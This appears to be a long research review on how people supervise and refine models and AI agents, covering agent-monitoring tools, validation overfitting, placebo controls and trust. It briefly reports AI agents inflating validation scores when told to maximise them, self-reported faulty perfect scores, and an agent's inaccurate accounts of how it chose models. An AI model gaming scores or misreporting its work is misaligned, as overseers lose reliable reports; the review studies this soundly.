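An AI agent's code often runs even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a sales-forecasting agent that deletes every row with a missing value. This removes each product's early sales history, because some features need more history than those rows have. The agent doesn't crash, and the report looks complete. The program, also called MUSE, monitors the agent's work, summarises it at five levels of detail and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. For the deleted rows, it explains the problem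 and offers three repairs, such as keeping rows with a partial history.

Chen, Tong and colleagues tested MUSE in a controlled experiment with 15 people from a wide range of fields. Five people used MUSE. Another five saw summaries with the same kind of warnings, but had to find and fix problems themselves. The other five saw the agent's raw logs and could reply in a chat. Each person had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting food delivery times or which customers would cancel a subscription. A task counted as a success only if the pipeline ran and the experimenters found no mistake in how it prepared the data, trained the model and evaluated it.

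| | Raw logs | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Average number of warnings fixed | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

All seven failures in the study took the full 30 minutes, so many of those participants may simply have run out of time. Every pipeline that someone finished earlier passed the check. The experiment shows that better summaries help people complete the task, but it offers little evidence on how often people approve a finished pipeline with a serious error, or whether those who saw raw logs did so more often.

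The warnings are also hard to interpret because Chen, Tong and colleagues don't report how many were correct, so nobody can calculate selective acceptance from their figures. If the averages are per person, MUSE users fixed about 14 of 36 warnings, while those with summaries fixed about four of 39. Both groups still succeeded in nine out of ten tasks, so either most of the unfixed warnings were unimportant or the experimenters' check missed problems that users had been warned about.

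Participants most consistently acted on warnings about method, such as the agent testing a model on only one split of the data, and requested seven revisions for these. More than half of the agents' recurring mistakes were unchecked assumptions about what the data meant, yet warnings about the meaning of the data or the subject led to only two revisions and one question. The opposite pattern would be more useful, because a program can detect a single split by itself but may lack information that a user has about what a column means. However, these participants worked with unfamiliar datasets, and a manager looking at her own company's sales might behave differently.

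Chen, Tong and colleagues also grouped the participants by how closely they checked the agent: three delegators largely trusted it, eight collaborators checked selectively, and four auditors examined the intermediate results. The delegators succeeded in five of their six tasks and the auditors in seven of eight (counted from the individual results). These groups are far too small to show that checking doesn't help, but they do show that a successful result is poor evidence that someone checked it.

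*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), a study of 22 analysts by Gu and colleagues, found that those comfortable with code checked the AI's work by reading the code directly, while others preferred explanations in words or went back to the original data when they couldn't tell how the AI had produced a result. Some users may therefore be unable to check a pipeline that others can inspect.

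MUSE users were the most confident in their results, but confidence did not reliably predict success. The group with summaries and warnings succeeded far more often than the group that saw raw logs, yet its average confidence rating was 2.60, compared with 4.20 for the raw-log group. Seeing problems that they couldn't easily fix may have worried them, while the raw-log group saw no warnings. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. Participants shown a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect accuracy.

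MUSE doesn't compare held-out accuracy with and without the user's interventions, or measure how often people miss leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into training and makes the model look better than it is. Both measurements would be especially useful for agent-built models. Counting missed errors requires knowing where they are, so an experiment described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) plants 36 errors in an agent-written paper. It asks machine-learning researchers to find them, some with auditing agents and some without any AI tools. The same approach could measure how often people miss a leak planted in a pipeline.

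### When experts reject the whole result

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied reviewers who knew the subject exceptionally well. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and computing resources for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper from 1 to 6.

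Both papers failed clearly, with grades of 2 and 1. The paper graded 1 is closely related to the problem of target distributions. It was about how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving cases from a different population than it was trained for. The agent considered and dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this step "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

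This differs from the other cases of rejection because the reviewers had worked on the same questions for months and could tell what the agent had failed to try. However, they reviewed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the experiment on population changes with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same weaknesses, although the agent did find and use a dataset with a real change in population.

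Both reviewers saw some merit in the papers. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run large experiments, and they recognised the early ideas as similar to their own. A collaborator could have kept those parts and objected when the agent gave up on them, but the reviewers saw only the finished work and could do little except grade it.

Other AI programs criticized the agents' work as it progressed. Across about fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. A person with the authority to make them change approach on the first day might have changed the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this because they deliberately kept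 people out of the research decisions.

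## When users declare a model finished

Finalising a model has greater consequences than accepting a suggestion. A user who accepts a poor threshold can still change it in the next round, but once she finalises the model, its predictions can start to affect people and its rules may never be checked again. Most of the experiments described so far ended there, and researchers scored the result. Evidence of what people check before they use a model for real comes from an older study.

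### Models that people built for themselves

For *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018), Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed 14 people who were building models for their own purposes without a degree in machine learning, statistics or mathematics. They also interviewed 10 consultants whom some non-experts had hired, and collected 98 survey responses from other non-experts. Most of the non-experts were trained software engineers.

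Most users considered the task complete once the model's percentage accuracy seemed good enough, and almost all treated that figure as the only measure of success. None mentioned overfitting, and none of the 14 interviewees doubted that their model was valid. Some put a model to use as soon as its accuracy looked good. Nearly half of the survey respondents had tried only one algorithm. When accuracy was too low, users added data or features or switched to a more complex model, but none had ever removed a feature.

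The consultants, by contrast, set checkpoints, such as refusing to train a model if too many values were missing, and went through each step with people who knew the subject. After a model went into use, they monitored the incoming data and the model's performance for weeks.

This is good evidence that many builders never asked how their model would do on new cases. It is weaker evidence of harm, because Yang, Suh and colleagues don't report how many flawed models people deployed or how badly any of them performed. They judged the models mainly from what the builders said about their methods. Stopping without a test on new cases can also be reasonable. One developer trained a model on sounds recorded in his home to tell him when the microwave had finished. The model worked only in his home, but he didn't need it to work anywhere else.

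### What newer studies record

The tools have changed a lot since 2018, but later studies rarely examine when users stop. In *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who used automated machine learning at work, most of them in technical jobs. Three described checking the program's results by hand, two followed its progress during training, and six made their own charts. Others may have done the same without mentioning it. Still, the interviews suggest that people with experience in machine learning check more than the 2018 non-experts did.

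*Evolving machine learning workflows through interactive AutoML*, a 2024 user study, recorded when participants stopped. A program improved its pipelines over up to 35 generations, and participants could intervene up to ten times. Of the participants, 65% ran all 35 generations and 15% stopped before the 25th. Those who ran all 35 may have wanted to continue, and those who stopped early may have been satisfied or bored. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) tested whether a chat interface makes it easier to train, choose and use models, but none of its four hypotheses concerned when users stop or what they check first.

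A tool can also add checks to the process. Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, asked 18 beginners, most with technical training, to outline a machine-learning workflow with any help they liked, including ChatGPT. Participants then revised their outlines using a guide that recommends methods for each step. The outlines improved, but scores on a quiz about choosing specific methods did not improve significantly. Everyone used the guide second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A beginner with a better outline may well include a held-out test but still use it to choose between models.

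### The best of ten versions

Rising accuracy is a weak reason to stop refining a model. CoExplain measures accuracy on the training records, so retraining tends to raise it. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes choosing a model's settings by its training error as a more extreme form of a problem that also affects validation data.

That problem is selection. Suppose a user has 200 validation cases and ten versions of the income tree, and every version has a true accuracy of 75%. By chance, some of the versions will do better than that on these 200 cases. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is:

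√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

If the versions make their errors independently, the best of ten will on average score about 1.54 standard errors, or 4.7 percentage points, above the true value. The user therefore sees almost 80% for a tree that is right 75% of the time. Choosing this version is harmless because the other nine are equally good, but the inflated score does harm if the user stops because 80% seems good enough, or tells others to expect 80%.

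A user who decides in advance to stop at 80% accuracy has a similar problem. A single version with a true accuracy of 75% has about a 6% chance of reaching 80% on 200 cases. With ten independent versions, the chance that at least one reaches it is almost half. The non-experts who adjusted their models until the accuracy looked good were following this kind of rule.

In practice, versions of the same tree don't make independent errors. If the 200 cases happen to be easy, all ten versions score too high together. One version can stand out only on cases that some versions get right and others get wrong. If errors were independent, exactly one of any two versions would be right on about 75 of the 200 cases. If small edits reduce this to 15 cases, the correlation between the versions' errors is 0.8. When every pair of versions has the same correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1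 − ρ), which here is about 0.45.

| Equally good versions compared | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 3.1 points |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic for a user making small edits. A user who compares a tree with several very different models is closer to the middle column. Even when the scores are correlated, shared luck can make them all too high or too low by about three points.

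### How large the problem is in practice

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured the effect in automated searches that each tried 500 settings of a learning program and kept the one with the best validation score. For a simple linear model with 500 records, split once into training and validation data, they estimate that the chosen setting's validation accuracy was about three points too high. With 5,000 records, the estimate falls to about half a point.

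The calculation above would give an excess of about 13 points for 500 independent versions, each with a true accuracy of 75% and scored on 100 validation cases. The real excess was much smaller, partly because similar settings produce similar models. The settings also differed in quality, and the researchers retrained the best-scoring version on all 500 records before testing it, which may have raised its test score.

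A search can produce an inflated score without choosing a worse model, so Schneider and colleagues examined the choice of model separately across several collections of searches. They excluded searches in which tuning could barely improve the model. In about 60% of the rest, the final model did as well on new data as any model that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the model the search started with. A user who keeps tuning because the score is rising will therefore usually do no harm, but would occasionally have done better to keep the first model.

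With enough validation data, the problem can almost disappear. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) calculates that if 257,397 models, each 75.6% accurate, were tested on 50,000 images, there would be a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. This assumes that nobody chooses a model in response to earlier scores. With 200 cases, the score of a single 75% accurate model is that close only about a third of the time.

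Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI agents that respond to earlier scores. The agents built models for eight datasets with large validation sets, most of them between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and showed little overfitting. They learned just as well when they were told only whether a new model had beaten the previous best. An interactive tool could give users the same limited feedback, so that they would have less random variation to react to. The amount of overfitting depended on the instructions, though. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what, the score was more than 10% better than on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

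In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) also found that unreliable scoring can do more damage than overfitting. They had agents build models for 30 past data-science competitions and ranked the results against the human entries. When agents split the data and reported scores themselves, their average rank was at the 57th percentile after 24 hours and was no better after 72. When a separate program scored every model on the same hidden cases, the average rose from the 72nd percentile at 24 hours to the 76th at 72 hours. In some runs, a faulty calculation gave a model a perfect score that no later model could beat, so progress stopped. A user who sees 100% accuracy should therefore look for a mistake before accepting the model.

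### Four reasons for the same click

A user who accepts a third suggestion for the income tree and immediately finalises the tree may have looked at the errors and found them acceptable. The user may also think the tree could be better but have no idea what else to change, be tired, or assume that the program knows best. The log would be the same in each case. Any of these reasons could explain C15's final acceptance in CoExplain and the low number of rounds in that experiment.

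These users need different responses. The first needs no help. The second may benefit from a very different suggestion. *FML-bench* (2026) compared research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, and an agent that searched more broadly when its progress stalled did better than six others. A stalled score may therefore mean only that one line of attempts has stopped producing improvements. The third user needs a way to save the tree and return to it tomorrow. The fourth needs someone to test the tree before anyone uses it.

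*A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2014) describes an automatic stopping rule for programs that choose which examples a person should label next. The rule averages the agreement between the last three pairs of successive models and stops the labelling when the average is high enough. Users can adjust how strict the rule is. This can spare them some pointless labelling, but successive models can agree because they make the same mistakes. High agreement therefore shows that more rounds are unlikely to change the predictions, not that the predictions are right.

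Three additional records would help to tell the four users apart.

| Record | What it helps to distinguish | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A reason, stated when the user finalises | Fatigue or lack of ideas from satisfaction or deference | One more question, and perhaps an embarrassing answer |
| The errors the user viewed for each group of people | Satisfaction after checking from deference | Time, and some skill in reading the results |
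| One held-out test after finalising | A sound decision to stop from a mistaken one, whatever the reason | Labelled cases that can't help to build the model |

Users should state their reason before they see the test result, or they may adapt it to the score. *ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) describes a similar safeguard in a program of the same name, where an AI agent builds equations from physical measurements. The agent never has access to the test data, and the program records its recommended model before any test results are available. If a user has seen those results and asks for another round, the program labels the new models "test-informed". It also logs whether a round ended because the agent declared its models complete or because it reached a limit on time, cost or number of responses. Most of this would be easy to copy in a tool for people.

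A stated reason can still be wrong. Derner and colleagues checked the agent's written accounts of 30 recommended models, and nine contained inaccurate or unsupported claims about how it had chosen the model's structure. People may also misremember, or say they checked the model because that sounds better than admitting they were tired. Their reason is more credible if the log shows that they opened the relevant errors.

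Looking at errors by group is the most demanding of the three. The *What-If Tool* (2019), which presents a tool for examining a model's performance and fairness without writing code, reports that many users were meeting some of the tool's concepts for the first time. Users were also confused when the display changed constantly as they moved a control, so the developers made it more stable. Scores for small groups can also be misleading by chance. If a user divides 200 validation cases into ten groups of 20, and the tree's true accuracy is 75% for every group, the worst group will still score only about 60% on average. A user who then edits the tree to help that group may be responding to random variation.

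The held-out test takes little effort but uses up data. A user with 500 labelled cases who sets aside 200 has only 300 left for training, and the resulting estimate still has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The test can also support only one decision, because reusing the cases turns them into validation data.

Yang, Suh and colleagues propose that users choose, before building anything, example cases that the finished model must get right. The program would warn them if the selection were one-sided, such as only high earners. Users would then have a criterion for stopping that they had set before seeing any scores. The proposal suits people who think in terms of inputs and outputs, as the non-experts did, but the 2018 study did not test it. A few hand-picked cases also can't replace a held-out test, because a tree can get all of them right and still be wrong about a quarter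 of the other people.

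## Whether feeling in control means having control

A user may call a model finished because she feels she has shaped it. She may feel this because she has a control, because the control changes the model, or because the change serves her purpose. But she can have a control that does not change the model, or one that changes it in a way that does not serve her purpose.

Suppose the income tree comes with a slider for the importance of education, and the user wants better predictions for people in her region. If the slider isn't connected to the learning program, moving it changes nothing. It is then a placebo control, a setting or feedback channel that appears to change the system but does not. If the slider is connected, moving it may give education more weight and still make the predictions for her region worse. One engineer in the contracts study had this second problem, because the rules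 she chose worked badly on other companies' contracts.

The slider moves the same way whether or not it helps. To find out whether it changes the trees, the user has to compare them before and after she moves it. She also needs held-out records from her region to find out whether it serves her purpose.

### Settings that do nothing

The best-known evidence on placebo controls comes from social media, where people choose what to read rather than build a model. In 2018, Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that supposedly set the popularity of the posts in their Twitter feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had the slider, even when it only shuffled the posts. Some came up with reasons why posts that contradicted the setting still fitted it. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase at about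 one point on a seven-point scale.

Hsu's team, which included Vaccaro, suspected that part of this increase came from people enjoying having more to read, rather than from a placebo effect. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so people without a slider saw only those ten, while people with one, even a sham one, could bring up others by moving it.

The later experiment used a feed that kept loading posts as people scrolled. The main analysis covered 762 people from a random sample of US adults, each of whom browsed for one minute. The working slider filtered posts by their number of likes. The placebo slider divided a shuffled feed into seven parts and showed a different part at each position. Other groups had either no setting or a button that only swapped the first two items in the feed. Comparing these groups let Hsu and colleagues test four possible reasons for greater satisfaction.

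| Possible reason | What should happen if it is right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed | Those who use it feel more in control and are more satisfied | Supported, with a small effect |
| Clicking is pleasant in itself | The swap button also raises satisfaction | No clear effect |
| People like having the option | Those who leave the slider alone are also more satisfied | No clear effect |
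| Random order brings up more interesting posts | A shuffled feed without a slider is more satisfying | No clear effect |

Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of a high score for feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The estimate for the working slider was, if anything, slightly lower, so people who moved a slider felt about equally in control whether or not it worked. But only 28% of those offered the placebo slider used it. If it had no effect on the rest, the average gain across everyone offered it was about one percentage point.

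Satisfaction changed even less. The largest difference between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between the working slider and a shuffled feed with no slider. The estimated benefit of merely being offered the placebo slider was therefore at most 0.13 points, far below the full point found in 2018.

The support for the first explanation is also weaker than it looks. Hsu and colleagues randomly chose who received a slider, but participants chose whether to use it, and those who did may already have been more inclined to feel in control. The analysis adjusts for some such differences, including how much people generally believe they control events in their lives. It doesn't adjust for participants' expectations, because Hsu and colleagues feared that asking about expectations would change them.

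A follow-up analysis of 123 Twitter users who browsed their own feeds found that those who had a slider felt more in control even if they never touched it, but that only those who used it enjoyed the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people may take "I felt in control" to mean either that they could have changed the feed or that they had changed it. A single question therefore can't distinguish having a control from having used it successfully.

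In experiments with sham AI, people also thought more highly of a system when they believed it did more than it really did. According to Hsu and colleagues' summary, people rated a random "emotion meter" for writing as accurate. In other experiments, people who falsely believed that an AI was adapting the difficulty of a game or of word puzzles felt more immersed in the game or thought they had performed better, even when the researchers described the AI as unreliable.

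None of these experiments involved building a model. A minute of browsing has no correct result, so the person has little to check the slider against. A user of the income tree can see whether a threshold moved, so she would more easily notice a control that did nothing. It is much harder for her to tell whether a real change helped, and her expectations could still influence that judgement.

### Correcting a program that never learns

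In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that asking people for corrections made them trust a system less. This suggests that a sense of control doesn't always make people think better of a system. The researchers had expected people to trust a program more if it improved after their feedback and less if it didn't, because research on human teams had found that members trust a leader more when the leader considers their input.

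The 153 participants reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. A program had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but the researchers had placed the boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 photographs. All participants judged whether the faces in each photograph were boxed correctly. In half of the experimental conditions, they also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause, supposedly for the update, made this more believable. The corrections actually had no effect, because accuracy followed a schedule fixed in advance, rising from 70% to 90%, staying at 80% or falling from 90% to 70%.

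People who made corrections rated the program as less accurate and trusted it less, whichever schedule they saw. Both differences were statistically significant but modest, accounting for roughly 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% in trust. People did notice changes in the program's accuracy, since the schedule accounted for about 40% of the variation in how they thought its accuracy had changed.

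Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. A user who agrees with the model's box moves on at once, but one who disagrees has to delete it and perhaps draw another. By the end, she may remember mistakes as more common than they were, and she may also resent the work of correcting them.

Participants who made corrections also rated how strongly they agreed that the system correctly used what they entered, which is more direct evidence of whether people can tell if a control works. The program ignored all of their corrections, but those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly than those who saw it stay constant, by about 0.7 standard deviations. They apparently attributed the improvement to their corrections, although it would have happened anyway.

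CoExplain users can easily make the same mistake. A user who edits the income tree, asks for a suggestion and sees a better score may credit her edit for it, even though retraining alone would probably have raised the score.

### What the 2026 experiments add

In the 2020 experiment, the people who made corrections also believed that the program was learning from them, so either the correcting or the belief could have lowered their opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tried to separate the two. In their first experiment, 107 people reviewed results from the face detector, whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some corrected the boxes and others only marked each photograph right or wrong. Within each group, some expected the program to update and others did not.

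Expecting updates made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes saw a greater decline in the program than the others did, but the effect was small and only just significant. The difference in perceived accuracy missed the usual threshold for significance (the reported p-value is 0.050, but the test statistic implies about 0.057), and trust did not differ significantly. Honeycutt and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. That is true of the 2020 experiment, but this one supports it only weakly.

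The new experiment isn't fully independent either, because it reuses the 2020 data for two of its four groups: the people who corrected boxes and expected updates, and those who did neither. Of the two new groups, one corrected boxes without expecting updates, and the other expected updates without correcting boxes. If correcting had a special effect on people who expect the program to learn, the analysis could not distinguish it from a difference between the earlier and later recruits. This matters because users in interactive machine learning normally both correct the program and expect it to learn.

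The other two experiments used text. A real but deliberately flawed classifier predicted whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each prediction. It was right 80% of the time. Some participants gave the classifier no feedback, some corrected its predictions and rated the highlighted words, and some also chose and ranked the words they considered most relevant. As with the faces, the promised updates never happened.

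The kind of feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust among 144 crowdworkers, or among 94 computer science students who saw the passages in varied orders. In both experiments, all groups, including the people who had given no feedback, wrongly thought the program was becoming more accurate. In the face experiment, all groups had wrongly thought it was getting worse.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective each task is. A face is either in the box or it isn't, so correcting the box means fixing an obvious error. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program one's own way of thinking.

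This is plausible, but they did not vary subjectivity within one experiment. The two tasks also differed in the type of material, the number of cases and whether the program explained its predictions. A significant result for faces and none for text doesn't by itself show that the effects differ, particularly when the result for faces is so weak. The effort of correcting could also explain the different results. Users had only two textbooks to choose from, so they could correct a text prediction almost as soon as they noticed it was wrong, but to correct a face they had to find it and draw a box.

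On the income tree, correcting a wrong label for someone whose income is known would be a fairly objective task, like correcting a face. Deciding whether the question about education should come before the one about hours would be more subjective, like choosing words. If subjectivity does matter, the same user might lose confidence in the tree when correcting labels but not when ordering the questions.

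### Feedback promised for later

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, studied a program that could learn from people, but only after they had finished. Participants imagined they were deciding whether to use a program to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball. Each person reviewed 20 emails. Some saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction, and others saw no explanation. Within each group, some people had no way to give feedback, some corrected or confirmed the labels, and some told the program which words should matter.

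Each of the two experiments had 180 participants. In the first, the program had learned from only 16 emails and got about 76.5% of test emails right. In the second, it had learned from 200 and got 94.4% right.

With the weak program, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, mainly because they revealed how poor its reasoning was. Giving either kind of feedback reduced frustration and raised trust. People were therefore most frustrated and least trusting when they saw explanations but could not give feedback. However, the analysis showed no sign that explanations did more damage when feedback was missing, so the two effects seem simply to have added up.

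People who supplied words also gave the weak program lower accuracy ratings than people who gave no feedback did. Supplying words thus raised trust but lowered perceived accuracy, so it is risky to treat one as a substitute for the other.

With the strong program, neither explanations nor feedback had an overall effect on frustration or trust. But people who had to supply words without seeing an explanation trusted the program less than people who neither supplied words nor saw an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback if they can't see why it is needed.

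After the sessions, the researchers applied each participant's feedback and tested the resulting program on other emails. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Program and feedback | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, labels | 76.5% | 83.6% | 30% |
| Weak, words | 76.5% | 86.2% | 41% |
| Strong, labels | 94.4% | 95.1% | 13% |
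| Strong, words | 94.4% | 95.8% | 25% |

The feedback therefore improved the program, especially when the program had seen few examples. This fits the earlier finding that user input helps most when data are scarce. The improvement was almost the same size whether or not users saw explanations, although many users would probably expect a difference.

People's expectations followed these gains only loosely. Participants rated how well the program would do on another set of emails, from "much worse" to "much better", and gave an average of 5.2 out of 7 for the weak program and 5.0 for the strong one. Supplying words improved the weak program by almost ten percentage points and the strong one by little more than one. The scale doesn't specify amounts of improvement, so these answers can't be called wrong, but they would be a poor guide to which program had benefited more. Labels improved the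 weak program by seven points, yet the people who gave them did not expect significantly more improvement than people who gave no feedback.

Many participants expected improvement without any cause for it. Among those who gave the weak program no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly classify an email it had got wrong earlier. Some believed that such programs learn from their mistakes as they run, a belief that can lead users to expect improvement even without a placebo control.

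### When the model follows a correction

In the studies so far, people could not watch a real model respond to their changes. Smith-Renner's dissertation, *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (published under the name Renner, 2020), examines this with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. In complaints to airlines, one topic might contain "bag", "lost" and "luggage". Users could change a topic in nine ways, for example by adding a word or splitting the topic in two. They were building a model, but its held-out accuracy could not be measured because there are no correct topics to compare with.

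Renner separates an update's adherence, which is whether the model incorporates the user's feedback as expected, from its stability, which is the absence of other, unexpected changes. A program can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a user of the income tree asks the program to add a question about age and locks the hours threshold at 40. If the new tree includes age but drops education, the program has followed her request but also made a change she didn't ask for. If the new tree changes the hours threshold to 36, the program has failed to follow the lock, which can happen in CoExplain.

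Renner compared three ways of building an interactive topic model, which differed in how well they followed users' changes, how stable they were and how quickly they updated. Participants disliked slow updates most, then models that didn't follow their changes. They disagreed about instability, because some enjoyed unexpected changes that brought up interesting information.

The measurements show how easily people can miss a difference in control. Calculated scores differed significantly among the three approaches for adding a word, reordering words, creating a topic and splitting a topic, but participants' ratings differed significantly only for the first two. Participants may not have noticed whether the program had created or split a topic properly, or their ratings may have differed too little for the study to detect. *Digging into user control*, a paper on the same two properties, focuses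 on controls whose effects are easy to check, so people may miss even more when the effects are harder to see.

The three approaches differed in how well they followed users' instructions, but not significantly in how much the topics improved during the session. Renner measured improvement by coherence, which is higher when the words in a topic often appear together in documents. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence, and a user may have a good reason to want a less coherent topic. Still, the result is consistent with treating following instructions and improving topics as separate questions.

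Feeling in control and having control can also conflict, as in the email program, where a user's edit has less effect as the data grow. Such a program could avoid misleading the user by showing how much it applied her edit and why it went no further.

### A little control over the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when they would do better to keep using them. Honeycutt and colleagues summarise the 2018 result as showing that even minimal control reduces this aversion. Similarly, in the experiment from the first section, people were more likely to rely on a model if they could adjust its predictions.

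The result can be read as a benefit or a warning, depending on how good the algorithm is. Suppose a model's income predictions are each wrong by $20,000, and users may change any prediction by up to $2,000.

| Error of the person's own predictions | Error with the adjustable model | Effect of switching to the model |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $18,000 to $22,000 | At least $8,000 better |
| $10,000 | $18,000 to $22,000 | At least $8,000 worse |

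Being allowed to make small adjustments works very well for the first person, because it persuades her to use a better predictor and even her worst adjustments can't do much damage. For the second person, it makes a poor model more attractive and stops him from correcting it properly. Tightening the limit reduces the damage users can do to a good model, but also how much they can improve a bad one.

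These people are not building a model, because their adjustments don't change its rules. But the warning also applies to tools that let people make small edits. If a user becomes willing to adopt an income tree because she could move one threshold from 40 to 39, she is responding to having some influence. Her willingness is not evidence about the other thresholds, which she may never have considered.

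### How satisfaction can rise while trust falls

Having control made people slightly happier with a feed and more willing to use an algorithm, but correcting a program's output on images of faces made them trust it less. The results may differ because the experiments measured different judgements after different activities, but no experiment has varied the possible causes one at a time.

The ratings measure different things. Someone who says she enjoyed a feed is judging her own experience, and someone who chooses an adjustable algorithm is comparing it with her alternatives. Neither has to believe the system is accurate. The same group can trust a system more while rating it as less accurate, as the people who supplied words to the weak email program did.

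The two studies also asked different questions about trust. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performs reliably, which concerns what people had just seen. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the program to sort their boss's emails. These participants knew that the program would use their feedback after the session, so some may have been judging the improved version they expected. The people correcting faces had already seen what followed their corrections. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they trusted the program less even when its accuracy had risen.

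The participants' tasks also differed. Hsu and colleagues offered a slider that people could ignore, and most did. Honeycutt and colleagues required people to repair every wrong box, which was a chore and drew their attention to the program's failures. Feedback was also compulsory in Smith-Renner's study, but people gave it on every email, including those the program had classified correctly, so it may have drawn less attention to the errors.

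If this is right, the design of an editing tool could raise or lower users' opinions of a model without changing the model. Asking a user to review 20 people whom the income tree has misclassified would probably lower her opinion of it. Letting her choose a threshold and then showing her a higher training score would probably raise it, though the tree's held-out accuracy could be the same in both cases.

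CoExplain's design is closer to the second case. Users decided when to ask for a suggestion and could see their own rules in the result, so their favourable ratings are unsurprising and can't show whether their edits helped. A user who has spent an hour correcting errors may be just as mistaken in the opposite direction and reject a tree that would have worked well for her.

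## Study designs that separate refinement from acceptance

Users can think better or worse of a model that hasn't changed, so researchers also need records of what users did. The acceptance rate is the easiest record to collect, but careful and careless choices can produce the same rate. Suppose two users each see 80 suggestions for the income tree, 40 sound and 40 flawed.

| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate | Selective acceptance |
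|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 36 of 40 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 80% | 20 points |
| User B | 40 of 40 (100%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 80% | 40 points |

If every sound suggestion corrects ten predictions and every flawed one spoils ten, A's choices add 80 correct predictions and B's add 160. Selective acceptance reflects this difference, but a user who accepts everything and a user who rejects everything both score zero. A study should therefore also report the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions separately.

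*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but this rate doesn't measure whether they were right to agree. Most also measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) or under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

For these measures, a suggestion is sound if applying it to the user's current tree raises held-out accuracy on the target distribution. A suggestion with several changes can be sound as a whole and still include a harmful one, so researchers should also score each change separately.

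### What to log

The following log is invented. The researcher calculates the last column after the session, so that neither the user nor the program can respond to it.

| Time | Event | Correct predictions on 2,000 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The program suggests lowering the hours threshold from 40 to 36, lowering the education threshold from 12 to 11, and adding questions about age and investment gains | 1,400 |
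| 0:45 | The user accepts all four changes | 1,480 |
| 1:30 | The user removes the age question | 1,496 |
| 2:10 | The user moves the hours threshold from 36 to 38 | 1,490 |
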